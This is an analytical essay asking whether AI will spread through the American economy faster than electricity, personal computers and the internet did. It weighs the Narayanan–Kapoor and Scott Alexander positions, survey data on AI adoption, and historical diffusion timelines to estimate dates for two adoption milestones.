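# Will AI Spread Through the Economy Faster Than Earlier General-Purpose Technologies?

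## The question and the two main answers

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists the factory system, chemical engineering and the internet.

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such technologies as having three characteristics. First, many sectors use the technology as an input (pervasiveness). Second, the technology has room for technical improvement, which, the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau add, should keep lowering costs for users. Third, as the technology improves, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive (innovational complementarities).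 For example, when chips shrink, a hearing aid maker can design a smaller hearing aid without having to invent a smaller chip.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also found a reason for delay. The makers of the technology and the firms that use it depend on each other's next inventions, which each has trouble predicting. If they deal with each other only as buyers and sellers, both innovate "too little, too late."

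Nearly everyone in the debate over AI's spread accepts that AI is general enough to count as a general-purpose technology. They disagree about whether it will take decades to change how most work is done, as electricity and computers did. On the slow view, organisations, rules and human learning will hold AI to that pace even if the models improve quickly. On the fast view, AI will spread in years.

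### From invention to diffusion

"AI is spreading fast" can refer to several processes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton, separated four of them in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight Institute. They define invention as developing new methods that extend what AI can do. Product development, which they call innovation, turns those methods into something a customer can use. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require new structures inside firms, new norms and new laws.

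Narayanan, in World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, takes one example through the stages. The invention is the large language model, a program trained on a huge body of writing to produce text, including computer code. A company then builds a code editor around the model that lets a user describe a change in plain words and get working code back. Next, individuals start making simple apps with it. A café owner who has never programmed, for example, might make a tool for staff rotas. Narayanan's example for the last stage is "extreme personalization", which roughly means that people routinely make software to suit themselves instead of buying a standard package. By then, software firms have had to change what they sell, and employers have had to decide who checks home-made programs and who is responsible when they fail.

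Deployment, the release of a capability to users, is distinct from diffusion, though the two are easily confused. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a switch that picks the right model automatically. So an awkward product caused at least part of the delay, and a redesign removed that part almost at once.

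### The slow view

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but they expect the change to take decades because limits on speed act at every stage. They offer this as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

In product development, the main limit is the harm that mistakes can do. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies gather more realistic data, which improved the driving. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this loop took over two decades because safety limited how much a company could scale up from one round to the next. Tacit knowledge slows development further. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to learn about each sector, and sometimes each firm, separately.

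People adopt a technology only as fast as they change their habits. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% within three years. But most of the 40% used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The two adoption rates are also hard to compare because a personal computer cost far more to try than a chatbot does. Organisations change even more slowly than individuals. In an example that Narayanan and Kapoor take from economic history, factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings and the work inside them.

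The limits are strongest where an error can do serious harm. In earlier work, the two had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems used simple regression models, a decades-old statistical method, with a small set of hand-picked inputs. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to catch beforehand. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already spotted the problem. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration formally require this kind of caution.

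This evidence is decent for courts, insurers and hospitals but weak for offices where a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of somebody's time. For those offices, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on the argument about habits and organisations.

In the slow view, AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. When many people found GPT-5 disappointing and interest in the essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor told their new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood the essay. Many of the limits come from law, institutions and the social harm of experimenting on people, and an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

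Narayanan was still speaking of decades in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. His test case is software engineering, where AI has advanced furthest and people have adopted it fastest. He divides the job roughly into thirds, which are deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, including checking it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. AI now writes most of the code, he says, yet the number of employed engineers is still growing, and deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved. This is good evidence against a sudden end to the profession. But AI has also taken over the central task of a large occupation within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, which is faster than a timescale of decades would suggest.

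The argument also has a gap. Narayanan and Kapoor regard their core thesis as a very weak claim, and it is hard to deny that a capability must pass through products and users before it changes an economy. But a process with many steps can still be quick. To conclude that this one will take decades, they need to estimate how long each limit will last, and for that they rely mostly on the record of earlier technologies.

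In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it, so their case for slow economic change is separate from their case about misuse. They report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument but remains much more worried about the risks.

### The fast view and Alexander's reply

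One answer is that AI will spread faster because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people almost as soon as it is ready, whereas factories couldn't use electric power until they had generating stations, wires and motors. The price of a given level of performance also falls, so people have less and less reason to wait because of cost. And AI can do some of the work of its own installation, such as writing the code that connects it to a firm's older systems or answering new users' questions, while with earlier technologies people had to do all of that work.

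Scott Alexander used this to answer Narayanan and Kapoor directly in the AI Futures Project's 2025 piece *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Alexander is a doctor and essayist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it far surpasses human ability. He first objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads.

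Alexander thinks workers can start using AI without a formal rollout because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. He says this makes fitting it into a job "near-trivial", much as a lawyer can consult a paralegal without redesigning the firm. To acquire a sepsis predictor in the 2010s, a hospital would have had to hold long meetings, pay a vendor millions, hire specialists to integrate the tool and send its doctors on courses. A doctor today can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether the plan misses anything, without anyone approving a purchase. Many people use AI at work against company policy. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

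He also thinks that the only adopters who really matter are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply to them. He regards the main disagreement as being about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He and his colleagues expect this loop to begin within two to ten years, and expect the results to make today's judgements about what AI cannot do irrelevant. He concedes that industry presents more barriers, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories, but expects AI to help overcome those too.

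In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point. They explained that recursive self-improvement is decisive for Alexander but not for them, because no improvement in an AI system's technical design would overcome bottlenecks outside the system. On the speed of diffusion, they said that people who see rapid adoption are usually looking at deployment.

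They also use doctors as an example. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The wide gap between that 12% and Alexander's 76% suggests that the two surveys measured different things. Neither figure gives the share of medical decisions that AI changed, which would be more useful to know.

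They conceded that instant deployment "probably made diffusion slightly faster". They said diffusion feels dramatically faster because people must now decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

### A disagreement about causes

Even if the two sides agreed on a date, they would still disagree about what causes delay. Self-driving cars are the clearest example. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from two decades of development that the world limits how fast a system can safely learn. Looking at the same period, Alexander notes that teenagers learn to drive on the same roads in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He therefore attributes the delay to the machine, which needs far more data than a person does. On his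 account the delay shrinks as models improve, while on theirs a good part of it stays. Both explanations are probably partly right, because learner drivers also benefit from a licensing system that already accepts human beginners, and a car company cannot gain that acceptance by making its system more data-efficient.

They are also partly describing the speed of two different things, adoption inside AI companies and spread through the wider economy. Fast adoption inside AI companies affects the wider spread only if its results loosen the constraints elsewhere. Alexander believes they will, since sufficiently capable AI could help cut red tape. If they don't, much of both accounts would still fit a world in which AI companies run largely on their own models while most hospitals and building firms have barely changed.

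The two views give different causes, so they lead to different forecasts. On the fast view, AI should spread quickest in the kinds of work where the models have improved most, and each large improvement should speed it up. On the slow view, the pace should depend much more on how hard the work is to reorganise and how serious the errors are. Software engineering can't show which view is right because both predict fast adoption there. The models have improved greatly at it, but programmers also need no licence and can test most of their work easily.

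Estimating how fast AI will spread requires a definition of spread and a starting date. Earlier technologies can then provide a first figure, which needs adjusting for falling prices, organisational change, AI's help with its own adoption, licensing, liability, and the supply of computing and power. The record of past forecasts provides a check on the resulting estimate, which helps indicate how much time people will have to adapt.

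## Decide what counts as spread and when the clock starts

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares survey estimates of AI use at the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, and about 41% of workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, for their jobs. About 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used large language models, and 78% worked at firms that used any kind of AI. These figures measure different things, and the spread of earlier technologies can also be measured in different ways. We therefore have to choose what to count, and from which year, before we can say whether AI is spreading faster than electricity did.

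### Access

Access is the loosest measure. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI at work, because all of a firm's staff count even if only a few of them use the tools.

Counts of sign-ups have a similar weakness. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call it the most misleading item in the case for rapid adoption. The other services had particular reasons to start slowly. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify at first admitted people only by invitation, and Netflix launched with few titles and a subscription fee. Fast early growth also doesn't guarantee later success, since Threads, a social media app, grew as fast and then disappointed. And two months is too short to show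 whether people reorganise their work, which is the harder part of adoption.

They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, so growth slowed soon after the chart ends. That objection has held up less well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reproduces press figures of 110 million users in January 2024 and 500 million in April 2025 in *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Growth therefore picked up again after the initial slowdown.

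The objection to counting access as spread still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", and their best evidence is still that under 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on a given day.

### Any use

The next measure is the share of people who use AI at all. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, ran the survey behind the best-known comparison with earlier technologies. In August 2024 they questioned about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, copying the wording of a government survey that had asked about computers since 1984. They put adoption at about 40% for generative AI after two years, 20% for the personal computer after three, and 20% for the internet after two.

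In a revised version with a second round of interviews, Bick and colleagues separated use at work from use at home. Nearly all of generative AI's lead over the computer came from home use. At work, 27% used generative AI after two years, and 25% had used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. People had to buy their own home computers, so that gap is partly due to price.

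The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* revises its estimate of overall use in late 2024 from about 40% to 45%. It also reports faster adoption at work than the computer had, whereas the earlier version found the two level. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that overall use had reached 54.6% by 2025.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from data on American households. Electricity took around four decades to go from almost no homes to 70%, but later technologies spread faster. If that trend had continued to 2022, a product launched then would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of homes and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later. Epoch AI compared individuals with households and inferred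 the number of American users from website traffic, but any resulting errors are unlikely to account for the eight-year gap at 30%.

If any use counts as spread, AI is ahead of earlier technologies. But a programmer who works with it all day and someone who drafted one email with it last month can both answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

### Intensity of use

Bick and colleagues also asked people how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long. From the answers, they estimated that people used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor based their objection on this estimate. In a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, they argue that generative AI may well have spread "much slower" than the computer, depending on the measure.

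That is possible, but the data can't establish it. The 1984 computer figures come from a yes-or-no question, so there is no estimate of hours to compare with AI's. The range is also out of date. The same team raised it to between 1% and 5%, then to between 1% and 7%. Their quarterly tracker, summarised in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, now gives 4.1% for the third quarter of 2024, above the top of the original range for that summer, and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026.

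Over those seven quarters, the share of workers using AI in a given week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Together, the two series imply that assisted hours per weekly user rose only about a tenth, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users rather than from existing users using AI more. By workers' own guesses, the time they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours.

Token counts suggest much faster growth than user counts do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's token volume (roughly, the amount of text its models handle) grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of users grew about threefold at most, so Epoch AI infers that tokens per user may have risen up to twentyfold. Some of that increase could come from longer answers rather than more work, and Altman did not say which tokens he meant.

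Surveys of hours also understate AI's role when people delegate whole tasks, and this problem will grow. If a worker spends five minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works alone for three hours, a survey of the worker's time will probably record five minutes.

### Use by firms

The longest official series on AI use by American firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in the autumn of 2025. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes how the question changed in November 2025 to cover AI "in any business function". A firm that used AI only for marketing or accounts could now say yes.

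The share jumped at once to 17.3%, the think tank EIG reports, and reached 24% by October 2026, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a paper from the company micro1. On the new question alone, firms' use rose by about two fifths in eleven months, which is still quick, but joining the old and new series would make it look as if use had more than doubled in a year. Allen found that the new wording raised the figure for manufacturing by 159% and the figure for professional services by only 47%, so the old question had missed relatively more of the AI use in factories' back offices.

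The series counts a two-person bakery and a national bank equally, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Allen thinks this explains much of the gap between the 18% of firms in the Census survey and the 78% of the labour force in the survey of executives. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the bureau's own data, reports only 32% when firms are weighted by employment. That leaves most of the gap unexplained. Executives may count more minor uses, or feel pressure to report that their company is keeping up, a bias Allen also raises.

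A firm's saying that it uses AI also doesn't show how much it uses. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, November 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly but concludes that most firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all. This Federal Reserve staff paper is based mostly on analysis from June.

### Spending

AI developers' revenue could substitute for surveys, since people tend to pay for what they find useful. Epoch AI reports that the major developers' combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew more than tenfold in the two years after early 2023, to billions of dollars. Carollo and colleagues say that these companies now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. However, such revenue figures are unaudited, and many reach the public through the press.

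Even accurate revenue figures would be an imperfect measure of AI's spread. They leave out free use, and in April 2025 only about one in twenty-five ChatGPT users paid. When the price of a token falls, use can grow much faster than sales. Revenue also doesn't show how widely AI is used across the economy. Allen notes that software engineering and a few similar fields might consume enough tokens to justify much of the investment in AI, so revenue could be high even if most workplaces changed little.

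Counts of paying customers may not represent businesses as a whole. Data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, put the share of American businesses paying for AI near 40% in mid-2025, when the Census figure was around 10%. Epoch AI warns that Ramp's customers may be early adopters.

Investment is an even worse measure of spread, because it reflects what investors expect people to use later. Esposito and Zhang, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that private AI investment in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025.

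### Redesigned work

Work counts as redesigned when the technology has led an employer to change who does what, in which order and with whose approval. This measure matters most for wages and output, but no official survey tracks it.

The nearest evidence is on how widely people use AI within particular occupations and tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share of occupations where at least half use it is only 40%. The drop is much steeper for individual tasks, such as drafting a contract or scheduling a delivery. In more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share of tasks where at least half do is below 3%. An employer can hardly reorganise a task around AI while most of the people doing it work without AI, so redesign has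 probably not gone far.

### When the clock starts

The other choice is the starting date. Bick and colleagues start each clock at the first mass-market product. They chose August 1981 for computers, when the IBM PC, the first to sell more than a million units, came out; April 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic; and November 2022 for AI, when ChatGPT came out. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that three popular computers had gone on sale in 1977. Computer adoption would look slower if the clock started then.

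Esposito and Zhang divide the early life of a technology into three stages: a breakthrough, a first usable product, and a mass standard, such as the IBM PC or ChatGPT. For AI, they choose AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, as the breakthrough and GPT-2, a text model OpenAI released in February 2019, as the first usable product. For electricity, the breakthrough is Edison's lamp and his Pearl Street power station, which opened in 1882, and the first usable product is the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls. They name no mass standard for electricity.

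The table shows how long each technology took to reach a given level, calculated from the dates and levels in Esposito and Zhang's paper.

| Level reached | From breakthrough | From first usable product | From mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: 10% of firms use it in production (October 2025) | 13 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Electricity: 10% of factory power (1904) | 22 years | 8 years | – |
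| AI: 45% of workers use it (mid-2026) | 13.5 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
| Computers: 46% of workers (1993) | 22 years | 16 years | 12 years |
| Internet: 42% of workers (2001) | – | 6 years | – |

If AI's clock starts at ChatGPT and electricity's at Pearl Street, AI took 3 years to reach a tenth and electricity took 22. Starting the clocks at AlexNet and Niagara instead gives 13 years for AI and 8 for electricity. If both clocks start at the first usable product, AI was faster by about a year, which is too little to mean much. The internet was also faster or slower than AI depending on the starting point: faster if AI's clock starts in 2019, and slower if it starts in 2022. The computer took over eight years longer than AI, whichever stage both clocks start from.

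The adoption figures for AI and electricity measure different things. A firm counts as an AI user if it used AI even once in a two-week period, while the 10% figure for electricity is a share of all the power that drove factory machines. The closest counterpart for AI is probably the share of work hours it assists, which was 6.3% about seven years after GPT-2. Electric motors reached 10% about eight years after their own starting point, so this comparison shows no clear lead for AI.

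The clock should start at the same stage for each technology, because comparing one technology's breakthrough with another's finished product is unfair. Of the three stages, the mass standard is the best start for AI. Hardly anyone could have used GPT-2 to do their job, and Epoch AI argues that it makes little sense to start from language models before about 2020, because they were so much less useful. Starting from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, would add only about two years. Electricity has no agreed mass standard, so the fair comparison is 1896 for electricity with 2019 for AI. That comparison deserves less weight because GPT-2 was barely a product.

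### Two milestones

A sensible milestone for use is when half of employed American adults use generative AI for their work in a given week. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% did. Asking about a single week leaves out people who tried AI once and stopped. The results can still be fairly compared with the old computer figures, because most people who used a computer for their job presumably used it every week. Computers passed the halfway mark between 1993 and 2003, at least twelve years after the IBM PC came out.

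Redesigned work reaches its milestone when half of American employees work for an employer that could not stop using AI in its main line of business without hiring people or reorganising. A firm whose staff only use AI to write emails faster would fail this test, while a factory that had removed its steam-driven shafts would have passed the equivalent test for electricity. Until surveys measure this directly, the best substitute is the share of tasks for which most of the people who do them use AI, now under 3%. This measure will miss tasks that agents take over completely, because nobody who does them will be left to survey.

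## How long earlier technologies took

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David used these figures in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Only 3% of American homes had electric light at the time.

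### Electric motors in factories

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows along the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped.

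The first factories to electrify mostly kept their existing shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, that put its new motors in the basement beside the engines they replaced and connected the motors to the old shafts with belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

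Swapping the engine for a motor could not save much money. Turning the shafts alone used between a third and three quarters of an engine's power, and the new motor still had to turn them. Fuel was also only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so cutting coal use by a quarter would have lowered a factory's total costs by less than 1%.

Some manufacturers went further in the 1890s and adopted group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then shut down one department while another worked late, and could build workshops in separate wings, which long shafts had made awkward. Group drive still had defenders in 1926.

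The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the plant. They could also run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings because the roof no longer carried heavy machinery. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that unit drive suited single-storey factories laid out in a line. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so they probably overstate the gains.

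The table combines the horsepower counts in Atack and Bateman, *Power in manufacturing*, with Devine's totals for all factory drive.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Share of motor capacity running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% |

A straight line between the 1909 and 1919 figures crosses the halfway mark in about 1918, 36 years after Edison opened his Pearl Street power station and 22 years after the power line from Niagara Falls opened. But the table combines motors that turned old shafts with motors built into machines, so redesigned factories must have become common after 1918.

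By 1904 most observers already expected unit drive to win for nearly all large tools, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. David and Wright attribute much of it to existing factories, because scrapping a serviceable plant built around steam or water wasn't profitable. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914–17, when large regional utilities were replacing small local generators. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, also cites power transmission and access to finance as factors. Firms there that electrified raised their productivity relative to those that didn't.

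When the gains came, they were large. David and Wright calculate that manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth on this measure accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity was only part of the reason. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to other prices, and investment was booming, so owners had the motive and the money to build new plants. If the economy had been weaker in the 1920s, factory electrification might have been even slower.

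### Steam and the personal computer

Steam took longer still. James Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776, but 93 years later, in 1869, steam supplied only slightly more than half of the power in American factories, and water wheels supplied the rest. By 1900 steam's share had reached about 80%. Steam's slow spread is a poor guide to AI, because American mills had plenty of cheap water power and the country industrialised well after Watt.

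The personal computer is a better comparison. Esposito and Zhang collect government figures for the share of employed Americans who used a computer at work: 25% in 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993 and 56% in 2003. If the share rose steadily between 1993 and 2003, it reached 50% in 1997, sixteen years after the IBM PC came out. The share who used the internet at work rose from 16% in 1997 to 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001, and was still 42% in 2003.

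That pause matters for forecasts based on AI's early growth. Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to adoption, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. In the usual formula, the share of adopters at time t is c / (1 + e^−(a + bt)), where c is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a sets the timing. Until growth starts to slow, forecasters can learn little about c from the data. A series that has climbed quickly to 40% could level off at 45% or at 90%.

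The curve also describes only whether people adopt a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that it no longer fits once the data include how much each adopter uses the technology. So it may help forecast how many people use AI each week, but it is a bad way to forecast how much work will be redesigned around AI.

### The 45-year average

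The best-known general estimate is that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. It comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by the economists Comin and Hobijn (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies include steamships, railways, cars, aircraft, telephones, electricity, personal computers, the internet and MRI scanners.

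Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. Use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If two countries are otherwise alike and use is still climbing steeply in one of them, that country probably started later. A draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), sets out the equation they fitted:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)]

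Here m is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses, such as its tonnage of steamships, y is the logarithm of national income, y − l is the logarithm of income per person, and t is the year. T is the year of adoption, which they wanted to find. The term ln(t − T) grows at a rate proportional to 1/(t − T), so it adds ten times as much growth five years after adoption as fifty years after. They first fitted the equation to American data, then kept those values of β₂ and β₃ and, for every other country, looked for the T that best fit its data. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

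The estimated adoption dates for steam and motor ships are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American patent for a steamboat design dates from 1788, so the American adoption lag is 25 years.

The method often fails. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but they discarded 394 because the fitted curve put adoption more than ten years before the invention. The remaining lags varied widely, with an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39.

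More importantly, the 45 years are the average time from a technology's invention to its effective arrival in a country, across rich and poor countries. Both milestones for AI measure something different, so the figure is not an estimate of how long it will take for half of American workers to use AI. The study is more useful for its evidence on whether technologies have been arriving sooner.

### Whether the lags have really fallen

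In the draft, the lag between invention and arrival was on average 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies. It reports an average lag of 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 15 years for those invented after 2000.

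Some of this fall comes from the way the data are built. Nobody can yet observe a forty-year lag for a technology invented in 2000, so the data leave out countries that are slow to adopt recent technologies but include those that were slow to adopt the railway. The samples also consist of successes, since governments rarely keep long records of technologies that hardly anyone used. This selection hardly matters now for weekly use of AI, which is already common, but it matters more for work redesigned around AI, where the technology could still disappoint.

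Start dates matter here too. Comin and Hobijn date ships from a patent and aviation from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, so their 45-year figure should be compared with AI's progress since AlexNet rather than since ChatGPT.

Even so, the fall is probably at least partly real. Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before and after 1950, and every technology invented before 1950 had more than half a century to spread before their data ended in 2003.

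But lags can't keep shrinking at this rate. Fink and colleagues estimate that the internet reached Singapore with a lag of 7 years. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years per decade, the lag there would reach zero for a technology invented 16 years after the internet. They also found that lags fell more sharply in developing economies than in advanced ones. The United States was already an early adopter, so its lags had less room to fall, and the worldwide trend should shorten a forecast for American workplaces only a little.

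### Early arrival and deep use

A technology can arrive early in a country and still be little used there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) measures arrival and use separately, with data on 25 major technologies and 139 countries. It compares each country's growth curve for a technology with a common shape. A curve shifted to the right means the technology arrived later, and one shifted down means the country uses less of it at every stage. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them.

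Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, though the gap shows signs of closing for inventions since 2000.

This evidence compares countries, so it bears only indirectly on firms within one country, but the American timelines are consistent with it. Electric motors went from a quarter of factory power to half in about nine years. Computers reached a quarter of workers only three years after the IBM PC, then took about thirteen more years to reach half. The two measures differ, but these timelines show no sign that a faster start brings a faster second stage. In factories, most of the gain came from the second stage.

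### Which earlier technology AI resembles

The case that AI will spread quickly relies heavily on its running on equipment people already have, which is a real advantage. In earlier work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that whether a country had adopted a technology's predecessors was one of the most important influences on how quickly it adopted the technology, along with education, type of government and openness to trade.

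A power grid in 1882 would have removed some of electricity's delay, but much of the delay would have remained. In 1909 nearly two thirds of motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, so many owners had not waited for a utility. Cheaper power from utilities helped raise electricity's share of factory power from half to nearly 80% in the 1920s, but owners who already had electricity still kept their old shafts and buildings.

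The internet is a useful comparison for AI because, at work, it too ran largely on existing computers and telephone lines. Eight years after it opened to commercial traffic, fewer than half of workers used it for their jobs.

AI most resembles the computer and the internet in weekly use, and the computer alone in how work is redesigned around it, because an insurance office can reorganise around AI without tearing down its building, as a mill might have had to for electricity. Electricity is still relevant because it is the best-documented case of firms having a technology for decades before they rearranged their work around it. In 2000 David was still arguing that such changes take "decades, rather than years". *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) explains that new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits all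 have to develop together.

American farmers took from 1910 to 1960 to switch from horses to tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri (2013) show that a simple economic model can account for this delay without assuming that farmers were resistant or confused. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more labour, became uneconomical only once wages rose. If that holds more widely, the long lags of earlier technologies partly reflect prices and quality, and a technology that gets better and cheaper much faster could spread much faster. Farmers also had a reason to put off buying a machine that would soon look outdated, while an office that pays for AI by the month has much less reason to wait.

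### A starting range for each milestone

The first milestone is weekly use of generative AI at work by half of employed American adults. Computers took about 16 years from their mass-market launch to reach half of workers, and the internet took more than 8. These cases alone would put the milestone in the 2030s. But AI had already reached 39.2% by the second quarter of 2026, so it is better to estimate how long the remaining 10.8 percentage points will take.

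Computers went from 39% in about 1990 to 50% in about 1997. At that pace, AI would take about seven more years to reach 50%. At its own recent pace of 11 percentage points in seven quarters, it would take a little under two years. These estimates put the date between early 2028 and mid-2033, or about 5 to 11 years after ChatGPT. A stall like the internet's could push it later.

The second milestone is reached when half of American employees work for employers that have redesigned how work is done. No survey tracked the equivalent for earlier technologies, so the dates here are rougher. Factories probably passed it between 1918, when electric motors supplied half of the power driving their machinery, and 1929, when they supplied 78%. A central guess of the mid-1920s is about 30 years after the Niagara power line and 43 years after Pearl Street. If AI took as long from the matching stages,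 it would reach the milestone in about 2049, counting from GPT-2, or 2055, counting from AlexNet.

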